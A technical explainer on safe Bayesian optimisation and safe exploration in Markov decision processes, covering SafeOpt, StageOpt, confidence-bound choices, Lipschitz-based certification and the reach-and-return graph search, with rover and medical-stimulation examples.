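# Safe Bayesian optimisation on known graphs, and what changes when transitions must be learned

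## The problem: exploring without a fatal mistake

Safe exploration means learning about an environment without ever taking an action that violates a safety constraint, up to a stated probability of failure. The usual example is a planetary rover on terrain that nobody has mapped in detail. The rover can only climb slopes up to some limit, and it must learn which nearby slopes are within that limit without trying one that is too steep. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses figures from the Mars Science Laboratory, a NASA rover with a limit of 30°. The paper's test terrain contains a hill that the rover cannot climb and a crater that it can enter but never leave. The rover fails immediately if it tries the hill, while entering the crater ends the exploration without damaging the rover.

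NASA's *Spirit Finishes Pre-Winter Drives* (2010) describes a real case of getting stuck. In 2009 the wheels of the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust and churned into the soft sand underneath. In one attempt to free it that December, engineers commanded enough wheel rotation to drive ten metres, but Spirit moved only about 2 millimetres forward and 4 millimetres down. In January 2010 NASA gave up and declared it a stationary research platform.

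Mars is too far away to steer a rover live. For 28 years, human planners have studied the terrain, sketched a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart and sent it to the rover, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). In December 2025, an AI model planned two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, from orbital images and slope data, and engineers tested the commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. Both procedures assess safety on Earth before the rover moves. In safe exploration, the agent must make that judgement itself as it moves, using its own measurements.

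### Why learning from bad outcomes does not fit

Reinforcement learning is the standard way for a machine to learn how to behave in an unfamiliar environment. The agent acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards the actions that have led to rewards. It finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and many versions pick a random action now and then so that the agent does not overlook anything. This is harmless in a video game, where the agent can restart after losing a life, but a rover stuck in a crater cannot start again. Raising the penalty for a crash does not help much, because an agent that starts without knowledge receives the penalty only after it has crashed.

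Researchers have tried to fix this by adding constraints to the learning problem. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that most of this work guarantees safety only once learning has converged, or only in expectation. A guarantee in expectation covers only the average over many runs, so a single run can still end in a wreck. Other methods check every action during learning and block the dangerous ones. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, observe that these methods depend on a relatively accurate simulator. That is fine where such a simulator exists, but a simulator of unmeasured terrain would need the slopes that the rover is there to discover.

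### Three things the agent may not know

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions, a rule for the next state and a reward. For the rover, the states are the squares of a grid laid over the terrain, each one metre wide in the 2016 tests, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The transition function f(s, a) gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the route by which the agent got there makes no difference. The reward r(s) is what the agent gains by being in s, for example the scientific value of a rock. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the usual aim is the policy with the largest expected value of

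r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Safe exploration adds a safety function q(s), an unknown number attached to each state, and a threshold h. A state is safe if q(s) ≥ h, and the agent must satisfy this at every step, during learning as well as afterwards. If q(s) is minus the slope in degrees, h = −30 expresses the rover's limit. (Strictly speaking, a slope belongs to a move between two squares. Turchetta and colleagues handle this by inserting an extra state for each action, so a function of states is still enough.)

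An agent that does not know the reward r wastes time on dull rocks, while one that does not know the safety function q may lose the rover. Not knowing the transitions f is worse still, because the agent cannot tell where its actions lead, including the one it was counting on to retreat.

The agent can know f without knowing the terrain, because f gives only where each move would lead if it succeeded. In the 2016 rover model, f is defined as if Mars were flat, so "up" leads to the square above, whatever the ground is like. All the uncertainty about the ground is in q, which determines whether the rover may attempt the move.

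### Bayesian optimisation

The main tool for dealing with an unknown q comes from Bayesian optimisation, which originally involved no moving agent. Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of an unknown function that is slow or costly to evaluate. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018), each evaluation typically takes hours or costs real money, so often only a few hundred are possible. The input usually has no more than about twenty dimensions. The function is a black box that returns a value, often a noisy one, without derivatives or known structure such as concavity. Engineers have used the method since the 1960s to design systems, and machine-learning researchers now use it widely to tune neural network training settings.

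Bayesian optimisation combines a statistical model with an acquisition function. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It uses the measurements so far to predict the value at every point, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the measured points. Random forests and Bayesian neural networks are also popular, according to *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025). The acquisition function scores each candidate point by how useful a measurement there would be. The most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new value would exceed the best value so far. It tends to be large where the prediction is high and where the uncertainty is large, and without noise it is zero at points the agent has already measured.

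The agent first measures a few points spread over the domain and fits the model. It then measures the point where the acquisition function is largest, updates the model with the result, and repeats these two steps until the budget is spent. It returns either the best point it has measured or the point with the best predicted value.

In this ordinary version, a poor evaluation only uses up one unit of the budget. If the evaluation tests a treatment setting on a patient, it could also harm the patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives medical applications as one of its examples and requires every sampled value to exceed a safety threshold. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, is the starting point of safe Bayesian optimisation. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) notes that other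 methods for optimisation under unknown constraints look for a safe final answer but allow unsafe evaluations along the way.

### Decisions as nodes in a graph

The same 2019 paper uses a graph to connect Bayesian optimisation with the rover. Each possible decision is a node, and an arrow runs from node x to node x′ if the agent may evaluate x′ immediately after x. In Bayesian optimisation any point may follow any other, so the graph is fully connected. In a deterministic MDP the nodes are the states, the arrows are the transitions, and most pairs of nodes have no arrow between them. On a ten-by-ten grid, the fully connected graph has 9,900 arrows between different squares, while the graph for a rover that moves one square at a time has 360. The safety function and the instrument that measures it can be the same in both cases.

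Reinforcement learning in general does not receive the graph at all. The agent discovers an arrow by following it.

The settings are therefore ordered by how much the agent knows in advance about how it moves, from most to least. All except the first also require an initial safe set and some regularity in whatever the agent has to learn.

| Setting | What the agent receives about its moves | What it must learn |
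|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | any point may follow any other | the objective |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | any point may follow any other | the objective and the safety function |
| Known graph | f, deterministic | the safety function, in some versions also the reward |
| Known random transitions | the probability of each next state | the safety function, in some versions also the reward |
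| Unknown deterministic transitions | only that each action has one fixed result in each state | f |
| Unknown transitions in general | at most a prior model of the dynamics | the dynamics, in some versions also reward and safety |

Shinde and colleagues assume random transitions with known probabilities, so the agent can't tell where a skidding rover will end up but knows the odds. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) makes transitions deterministic but leaves the transition function f unknown, so the agent must infer the result of an untried action from transitions it has already seen nearby. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes unknown dynamics, and uses Gaussian processes to predict the next state from data collected in earlier episodes.

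The known graph is the simplest step beyond safe Bayesian optimisation. Murali and colleagues stress that SafeOpt may evaluate any point it has certified as safe, regardless of where it measured before. Its past choices affect its later ones only through the data they produced. On a sparse graph, past choices also determine the agent's position, and so which points it can reach next. The agent can use a safe square only if a safe path leads to it, and should enter it only if a safe path also leads back (a state with such a path is called returnable). The floor of a crater, for example, may be level, with a high value of q on every square, while every way out is too steep. A state or set of states that the agent can enter but cannot safely leave is called a trap. A fully connected graph has no traps, because every node has an arrow straight back to the agent's starting point.

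The known graph adds only these lasting consequences of a move. The statistical task is still to predict q from noisy measurements at other places. Working out which places connect to which is a new task, but it needs no extra measurements because f is known. A computer can search the graph again after each reading while the rover stands still. Putting the missing arrows back turns the problem into safe Bayesian optimisation again. Assuming that f is known is a strong idealisation. Real rovers skid, and Shinde and colleagues criticise the earlier algorithms for failing to account for this.

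### A safe place to start, and a function that does not jump

Even with a perfect graph, the agent may fail on its first step unless two further assumptions hold. The first is a safe seed, a small set of states known to be safe before exploration starts. Before any measurement, a typical model makes the same prediction with the same uncertainty everywhere. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that such a model cannot identify any point as safe with high probability, so the first evaluation could be unsafe. The seed has to come from outside the model, for instance from an engineer who knows that the landing site is flat.

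On a graph, the agent must also be able to travel between any two states in the seed without leaving it. Turchetta and colleagues observe that even a single state meets this condition if it has an action that leads back to itself. The requirement is stricter when transitions are random, and Shinde and colleagues assume a starting set in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it safe.

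The second assumption is regularity. If q could jump by any amount from one square to the next, a measurement in one square would carry no information about its neighbour, and the agent could learn about the neighbour only by going there. The common way to exclude this is a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance:

|q(s) − q(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′),

where d is the distance between the two states. Suppose that the rover measures a slope of 10° where it stands, and that slopes on this terrain change by at most 4° per metre. Then every place within five metres is at or below the limit of 30°, although the rover has visited none of them. If slopes can change by 20° per metre, the same measurement vouches for only one metre.

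The source of L therefore matters a lot. Murali and colleagues take L as known, and argue that it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the rival measure of smoothness, a norm tied to the Gaussian process model. In their 2019 experiments, Turchetta and colleagues did not use L to decide what was safe, because the constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate in practice. They relied directly on the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, which moves the assumption into the model without removing it. Measurements from inside the safe region cannot rule out a sudden change just beyond its edge. A smooth q also doesn't help if it describes the wrong property of the ground. A rover that measured only slopes would have had no warning of the sand beneath the crust that Spirit broke through.

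## Judging the safety of a state before visiting it

The rover has to use readings it took on other squares to decide whether to enter a new one. Most algorithms first turn the readings into lower and upper limits on q at every state, then use the lower limits and the Lipschitz constant L to certify that states the agent has never entered are safe.

### From readings to limits on q

A Gaussian process needs a kernel k(s, s′), a function that sets how closely the values of q at two states go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states and ℓ is a length scale. It is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for states several length scales apart. After t noisy readings, the prediction for any state s consists of a mean and a variance:

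μₜ(s) = kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(s)

Here yₜ is the list of readings. The vector kₜ(s) holds the kernel values between s and each measured state, and the matrix Kₜ holds the kernel values among the measured states. The measurement noise has variance σ², and I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds σ² to each diagonal entry of Kₜ.

The posterior mean μₜ(s) is the best guess at q(s), calculated as a weighted sum of the readings. The formula assumes a mean of zero before any data. In the variance, k(s, s) is the uncertainty before any measurement, and the second term is the part the measurements have removed. The readings yₜ do not appear in the variance, so the uncertainty depends on where the agent measured, not on what it found.

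Suppose k(s, s) = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the agent's only reading is 1.5. At the measured state, the mean is 1.49 and the standard deviation σₜ(s) is 0.10. At a neighbour with a kernel value of 0.9, the mean is 1.34 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Far away, where the kernel is zero, the mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1.

The limits lie a certain number of standard deviations on either side of the mean:

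Qₜ(s) = [μₜ₋₁(s) − √βₜ σₜ₋₁(s), μₜ₋₁(s) + √βₜ σₜ₋₁(s)].

The factor √βₜ sets how cautious the agent is. Sui and colleagues then intersect each new interval with the earlier ones, Cₜ(s) = Cₜ₋₁(s) ∩ Qₜ(s), and use the lower and upper ends of Cₜ(s) as the confidence bounds lₜ(s) and uₜ(s). States in the safe seed start with the interval [h, ∞), and other states start with (−∞, ∞).

Without the intersection, the agent could lose states it had already certified, because √βₜ grows over time and a low reading can pull the mean down. Intersecting the intervals ensures that the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises, so a certified state stays certified. The intersection is valid as long as every interval contains the true q. If one interval excludes q, later data cannot widen the intersection to include it.

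### Certifying a state from its neighbours

A safe state s′ certifies another state s if

lₜ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The left side is the value of q(s) if q(s′) is at its lower bound and q falls as fast as L allows from s′ to s. A state with lower bound l therefore certifies every state within a distance of (l − h)/L as safe.

In this example, the states lie on a line, one unit apart, with h = 0 and L = 0.5. Measurements at state 0 have bounded q(0) between 1.2 and 1.8, and the other states have no useful bounds of their own yet. A further measurement narrows the interval at state 0 to [1.55, 1.75]. The table gives the left side of the rule for each state, first with the lower bound at state 0 and then with the upper bound.

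| State | From l(0) = 1.2 | From u(0) = 1.8 | After the measurement, from l(0) = 1.55 | After the measurement, from u(0) = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

At first, the lower bound certifies states 1 and 2. State 3 fails, but it would pass if q(0) were 1.8. Measuring again at state 0 could therefore enlarge the safe set, which makes state 0 an expander. The new measurement certifies state 3 by a margin of 0.05. State 4 now fails even on the upper bound, so further readings at state 0 cannot certify any new state, and state 0 is no longer an expander. To certify more states, the agent has to measure closer to the edge of the safe set. A lower bound of 0.5 at state 3 would certify state 4.

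### SafeOpt

In SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, q is also the quantity to maximise, for example a muscle's response to electrical stimulation. Each round has four steps.

1. Update the bounds l and u with the latest reading.
2. Apply the certification rule from every state in the old safe set. The states that pass form the new safe set.
3. Within the safe set, find the expanders and the possible maximisers. A state is a possible maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set.
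4. Among the expanders and possible maximisers, measure the state with the widest interval u − l.

SafeOpt ignores any state that is neither an expander nor a possible maximiser, however uncertain its value, because that state cannot be the best one and measuring it cannot enlarge the safe set. The safe set often stays the same for several rounds while the intervals at its expanders shrink. When the set grows, new expanders and possible maximisers can appear.

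The guarantee has to allow for the starting point. If the agent can learn q only to within some accuracy ε, it can at best certify the states that satisfy q(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in the seed, then the states that follow from those, and so on until nothing is added. This is the ε-reachable set, and an excellent state outside it is out of reach for every algorithm that works this way. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never evaluates an unsafe state and, after enough rounds, returns a state whose value is within ε of the best in the ε-reachable set. The number of rounds t\* that suffices is the smallest one with

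t\* / (β γ) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε²,

where β and γ take their values at round t\*, |R| is the number of states that a noise-free agent could certify, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and γ measures how much there is to learn about q. The proof uses the behaviour of the expanders. Once all their intervals are narrower than ε, either the next reading enlarges the safe set or the agent has already certified the whole ε-reachable set.

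The tests compared SafeOpt with two variants of the same upper-bound method. GP-UCB always picks the state with the highest upper bound and ignores safety, while Safe-UCB picks the highest upper bound among certified states. On 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 different seeds each, SafeOpt ended closer to the optimum than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because its rule gave no priority to a mediocre state at the edge of the certified set, even when measuring that state was the only way to reach a better region.

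Sui and colleagues also ran the algorithms on recorded data. In one test the algorithms recommended films, and any rating below the data set's average counted as unsafe. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four were all above it. SafeOpt did make unsafe choices on the film data, but very rarely. The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because film ratings need not fit any kernel. The other test used data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, and GP-UCB again broke the constraint quickly.

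### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt compares the width of the interval at an expander with the width at a possible maximiser. This comparison makes sense when one function is both the objective and the constraint. If the objective is grip strength and the constraint is discomfort, the two widths are in different units, and the comparison depends on how the engineer scales them.

StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoids this by splitting the run into two stages. It allows several safety functions, each with its own threshold and Lipschitz constant, and a state must pass the certification rule for all of them. In the first stage, the agent measures only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until all their intervals are narrower than ε. In the second stage, it runs an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB inside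 the safe set. The guarantee gives one bound for completing the safe set and another for finding a near-optimal state within it. In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good states sooner. If the goal is only to map the safe terrain, the agent can stop after the first stage.

The same paper includes a test on a tetraplegic patient who was practising gripping. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose stimulation patterns for the patient's spinal cord. It chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 iterations its choices were better than the physicians' best. The test had one patient and no control group, and the model assumes that the patient's response did not change during the ten weeks, which is a strong assumption for somebody in rehabilitation.

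### How many standard deviations are enough

Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this does not justify setting √β = 2. First, the 95% applies to one state at one time, but a safe agent needs limits that hold at all states and in all rounds simultaneously. Second, the 95% is a Bayesian probability, averaged over all the functions that are plausible under the Gaussian process. The rover needs a guarantee for the fixed q of the ground it is on, with only the measurement noise treated as random.

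The formulas for β meet both requirements with four ingredients:

- δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts.
- σ is the size of the noise.
- γ, the information capacity, is the largest amount of information that t measurements could provide about q. It is larger for kernels that allow rougher functions.
- B is an upper limit on the norm of q in the function space that belongs to the kernel (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS).

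The functions in this space are built from weighted sums of kernel bumps, and the norm is large if q takes large values or changes quickly between states that the kernel treats as similar. For example, suppose two states have a kernel value of 0.9 between them, and k(s, s) = 1 for each. A function that equals 0.5 at both can have a norm as low as 0.51, but one that falls from 0.5 at one to −0.5 at the other has a norm of at least 2.24. A limit on the norm therefore rules out sudden drops, as a Lipschitz constant does, but the kernel determines how large a drop is allowed between two states.

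SafeOpt uses a formula from earlier work on GP-UCB, and the 2016 rover paper by Turchetta and colleagues uses it too:

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ).

The illustrative values B = 1, γ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, which do not come from any experiment, give a β of about 1.3 million. The confidence limits then lie √β, or about 1,150, standard deviations from the mean. With noise of σ = 0.1, the agent would have to measure the same state about 13,000 times to estimate q there to within ±1, even if β stayed constant, so exploring with these limits is infeasible.

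Later work found much smaller values. One common form is

√β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

which gives about 2.5 standard deviations for the same inputs and σ = 0.1. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* uses a version with √2 in place of 4, which brings the figure down to about 1.5. (That paper writes β for the multiplier itself, where SafeOpt writes √β.) The formula can therefore give fewer standard deviations than the rule of thumb, but only because B and σ are so small here. With B = 10 it would give more than 10.

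Even with the smaller β, the bound on the number of rounds is unrealistically large. With 100 reachable states, an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the same noise and γ held at 10, the condition for t\* requires more than 200 billion measurements with the old formula and about 400,000 with the smallest of the three values. The simulated runs of StageOpt lasted 100 rounds. The theorem establishes that exploration will finish, but it is of little use for planning the length of a mission.

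### What happens when the theory meets an implementation

Because the proven values of β tend to be conservative, programmers usually choose a constant instead. Fiedler and colleagues found √β fixed at 2, 3 or 4 in published work, including the 2016 rover tests, and knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven value. Such a constant can work well, but the theorem no longer applies.

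To find out whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each. With limits of two standard deviations, the limits failed to contain the function in about 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied very widely between functions.

A limit that fails at some state does not always lead to an unsafe measurement, since the agent may never visit that state. So they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. They compared SafeOpt using the fixed constant with Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes β in each round from the states the agent has measured, with a target failure rate of 1%. Real-β-SafeOpt still needs B, so they tried a value of B that was too low, the correct value and one that was too high.

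| Setting | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Computed β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The column for the worst function matters most because the theorem bounds the failure rate at 1% for every function that satisfies its assumptions. An average can be low even if more than a quarter of the runs on one function are unsafe. With B too low, the average was still under 1%. With the correct B, no runs were unsafe, but in almost a third of runs the agent could not start exploring.

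In these tests the researchers knew B because they had made the functions themselves, but an engineer with a real rover would not know it. Fiedler and colleagues argue that there is currently no way to derive B from realistic knowledge about a problem, and that guessing high does not help, because it stops the agent from exploring. The engineer cannot choose B by trial and error either, because the trials would have to be safe before anybody knew which settings were safe. This is the most serious objection to SafeOpt, because it applies before the agent has taken its first reading.

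### Repairs

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at state s′, it certifies every state s with

y − E − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

In the example on the line, a reading of 1.65 at state 0 with noise of at most 0.1 gives the same lower limit of 1.55, which certifies state 3 as safe. If L and E are correct, the agent is certain to stay safe, with no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose where to measure, so engineers can tune β freely, and a badly chosen kernel slows the search but doesn't endanger the agent. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. But it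 lacks SafeOpt's proof that exploration will eventually cover everything reachable, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some contrived cases.

All of this depends on L, which *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The agent cannot safely estimate L from its own data, because the measurements for the estimate would already have to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues dropped L in their 2019 experiments. Sui and colleagues mention that a state can also count as safe when its own lower bound from the Gaussian process is above h, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* uses the Gaussian process alone, partly to avoid having to set L as well. Without L, the agent's safety depends entirely on β and the kernel, which Fiedler and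 colleagues found unreliable.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no fixed noise limit E can cover every error, and some sensors produce extreme errors far more often than a normal distribution would. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with the largest of many artificial noise values drawn from a model of the sensor. A result from scenario theory gives the number of draws. For a single function, the settings in the paper's experiments require 71 draws in the first round and 158 in the hundredth, and each limit then has at most a 10% chance of being too small (with 99.9% confidence across all rounds).

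In a simulated example with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, their algorithm stayed safe while a standard one made unsafe choices. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the standard algorithm ran with a noise parameter of 0.00001, far below the actual noise. It shows the danger of a wrong noise model more than the weakness of the older bounds. Their algorithm still needs the exact norm of q, so the main objection remains.

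*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) calculates l and u without a norm or Lipschitz constant. It treats q as a random function that a computer can simulate. The user chooses a set of basis functions, which may contain jumps, and a distribution for their weights. The computer draws many complete functions, adjusts each one to fit the readings after allowing for noise, and takes the lowest and highest value at every state as l and u. The method needs many samples. For 100 states and one function, a 10% failure rate and 99.9% confidence, the basic formula requires roughly 2,500 sampled functions in each round, although the paper also derives a version that may need fewer. The researchers used the method to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm, without any safety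 violations.

The new guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in one respect, because it holds on average over the functions that the user's model can produce rather than for every function within a stated limit. If the model never produces a cliff, the limits will not allow for one. Users may still find it easier to judge whether fifty sampled landscapes resemble the real terrain than to justify a value for B.

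### Safe regions beyond a gap

Even with perfect limits, the certification rule cannot certify anything beyond the first unsafe state on the line. Suppose state 5 is unsafe. Any state to its left that could certify state 6 would also certify state 5, which is closer, and a correct rule never certifies an unsafe state. States 6, 7 and 8 may all be safe and better than anything on the left, but the agent will never learn this. In two dimensions, the agent can sometimes go around unsafe states, but it cannot enter a region they completely surround.

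One remedy is to borrow data from a similar system. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune simulated mobile phone antennas, where a bad setting leaves users without coverage. Before the first measurement, their algorithm finds the most similar antenna in the network and copies ten of its data points into the model. In one example, this produced three separate safe regions at the start. The approach assumes that antennas that respond alike to one setting, such as beam width, will also respond alike to another, such as tilt. If that is wrong, the agent can start by classifying unsafe settings as safe.

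GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija and colleagues published in 2023 for robot controllers, can reach safe regions that are not connected to the seed. Like its predecessor GoSafe, which introduced the idea, it relies on a backup controller. The agent tries controller settings that it has not certified and monitors the robot while they run. If the robot approaches a condition from which the backup might no longer rescue it, the backup takes over and the agent marks the settings as failed. This works because a bad controller usually takes some time to do damage. On a known graph, the agent violates the constraint as soon as it enters an unsafe state, so a backup would have no time to intervene.

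## Getting there and back on a known graph

The certification rule does not account for how the agent moves, so it can certify states that the agent cannot safely reach or leave. For example, it can certify the floor of a crater that the rover could never leave, or level ground on a plateau that the rover could reach only by crossing unsafe slopes.

Turchetta and colleagues (2016) deal with both problems by searching the graph before the agent moves. Their algorithm adds a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the current safe set and get back.

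### Reach and return

Let S be the current safe set and Z the set of all certified states, including those in S. The reach operator adds every state that is one move away from S:

reach(S) = S ∪ {s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a}.

The return operator works backwards. It adds every certified state from which one move leads into S:

ret(Z, S) = S ∪ {s in Z : f(s, a) is in S for some action a}.

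One application of the operator finds only the states that can return to S in a single move, but other states may need more. Applying the operator to its own result, ret(Z, ret(Z, S)), finds the states that can return in up to two moves, and n applications find those that can return in up to n. Eventually the set stops changing. This final set, written ret\*(Z, S), contains S and every certified state that has a path back to S through certified states.

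The repetition ends after at most as many steps as there are states. The operator never removes a state, so each step either adds at least one or leaves the set unchanged. Once a step adds nothing, later steps add nothing either, because they start from the same set. Turchetta and colleagues reach the same limit by noting that the shortest path back never visits a state twice, so it cannot have more moves than the graph has states.

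The new safe set contains the states that pass all three tests:

new S = Z ∩ reach(S) ∩ ret\*(Z, S).

This is the pessimistic safe set, because Z contains only states that are safe even if q is as low as the data allow.

The rule requires checking only one move out to a new state, but the whole path back. One move is enough because the safe set grows each round, and each new state becomes a starting point for the next round. The agent needs the whole return path before it enters a state because, once it is there, it may be too late to discover that no such path exists.

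### A graph with seven states

Suppose the safe set is {A, B} and the graph has these edges:

A → B, B → A, B → C, C → D, D → A, B → E, E → X, F → A.

Every state except X is certified. In round 1, reach({A, B}) is {A, B, C, E}, because B has edges to C and E. Starting from {A, B}, the return operator first adds D and F, which both have an edge to A, and then C, which has an edge to D. A third application adds nothing, because E's only edge leads to X, which is not certified. The return set is therefore {A, B, C, D, F}. Only A, B and C are in both sets, so C joins the safe set.

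In round 2 the agent can also start from C, so D is one move away. D has an edge back to A, so it joins the safe set too. Round 3 leaves the set at {A, B, C, D}.

| State | Certified | Reachable | Returnable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | from B | through D to A | joins in round 1 |
| D | yes | from C, once C has joined | to A | joins in round 2 |
| E | yes | from B | no, its only edge leads to X | stays out (trap) |
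| F | yes | no edge leads to it | to A | stays out |
| X | no | only from E | no edge leads out of it | stays out |

The example also shows why the return operator must be applied repeatedly. With a single application, C would fail because its only edge leads to D, which is outside the safe set. D would then never become reachable, and the agent would lose access to the loop from B through C and D to A, although every state on it is safe.

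C joins the safe set before D, even though the way back from C runs through D, so the rover has to rely on D's certificate to return. If D lost its certificate while the rover was on C, the rover would have no certified way out. Intersecting the confidence intervals, as in SafeOpt, prevents D from losing its certificate.

Even if the agent certified X by measuring it from a distance, E would remain a trap because no edge leads out of X. If X also had an edge to A, certifying X would let E join at once and X a round later.

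### Paths inside the safe set

The agent must be able to move between any two states in its safe set, because it may take its next measurement at any of them. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a path through certified states always exists. The agent can get from any state in the safe set back to the seed by following the return paths of successive rounds, and it can reach any state in the safe set from the seed in the same way. These two routes connect because the assumptions in the first section require that the agent can travel between any two states within the seed.

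The text of the 2016 paper describes a search for the shortest path inside the safe set, but its pseudocode and proof let the path use any certified state. On the example graph, only the search over all certified states works, because after round 1 the safe set is {A, B, C} and no path inside it leads from C back to A.

Murali and colleagues restrict the agent's path to the safe set. Here this would delay the agent by one round, until D joins the safe set. If the loop were longer, the algorithm could choose B as the target while the agent was at C with no permitted path to B. This cannot happen on a grid where the agent can reverse every move, because it can go back the way it came.

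In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues changed the procedure to repeat both certification and the graph search until the safe set stops growing, before the next measurement. C and D would then join the safe set in the same round. On a chain of m states in which each state certifies the next, the 2016 procedure needs m − 1 rounds and the 2019 procedure needs one.

The 2019 paper also repeats the reach operator, but its formula doesn't limit the repeated steps to certified states. Suppose X had an edge to a certified state G, and G had an edge to A. The formula would reach G through E and X, and G would pass the return test, so G would join the safe set even though the only path to it crosses X. This is probably an oversight, because the paper's explanation rules out states without a safe path to them. Limiting the repeated reach to certified states, as the return operator already does, fixes it.

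### A search that needs no trial

The agent did not have to move in the example, and the calculation takes little compute. The terrain in the 2016 tests measured 120 by 70 metres, which gives 8,400 one-metre squares and 33,220 moves between neighbouring squares. A program can find every returnable state by working backwards from the safe set, looking at each move only once.

An agent without the list of edges would have to take an action at B to find out where it leads. If it leads to E, the agent is stuck. Even correct predictions of q would not prevent this, because E is safe to stand on. An agent that knows the edges can calculate beforehand that E is a trap.

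The safety estimate and the movement analysis are therefore separate computations. The first uses measurements to determine which states belong to Z, and the second uses f to determine which of those states the agent may enter. Turchetta and colleagues say this separation is why their method needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier method, which solves a large linear program at every time step.

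The computations are separate, so researchers can replace one and keep the other. Murali and colleagues kept the reach and return operators but replaced the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts q at a state as a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ. The prediction error has two parts. Averaging over nearby states adds an error of at most Lλ, and more readings don't lower that bound. Noise in the readings adds an error that shrinks as they accumulate.

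The advantage is speed. The program stores running totals for every state, and a new reading changes only the totals of states within λ of the reading. Each update therefore takes the same time throughout the mission, whereas the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings.

If the program uses upper bounds instead of lower bounds, Z contains every state that could still be safe, and the same search gives the optimistic safe set. In the example, this set excludes both E and X, even if X might be safe, because no edge leads out of X. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from measurements that might certify X.

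The two computations still depend on each other's results. The agent can measure only where it can go, and certification starts from states in the safe set. F is certified, but the agent will never visit it, so it can't help certify anything further away.

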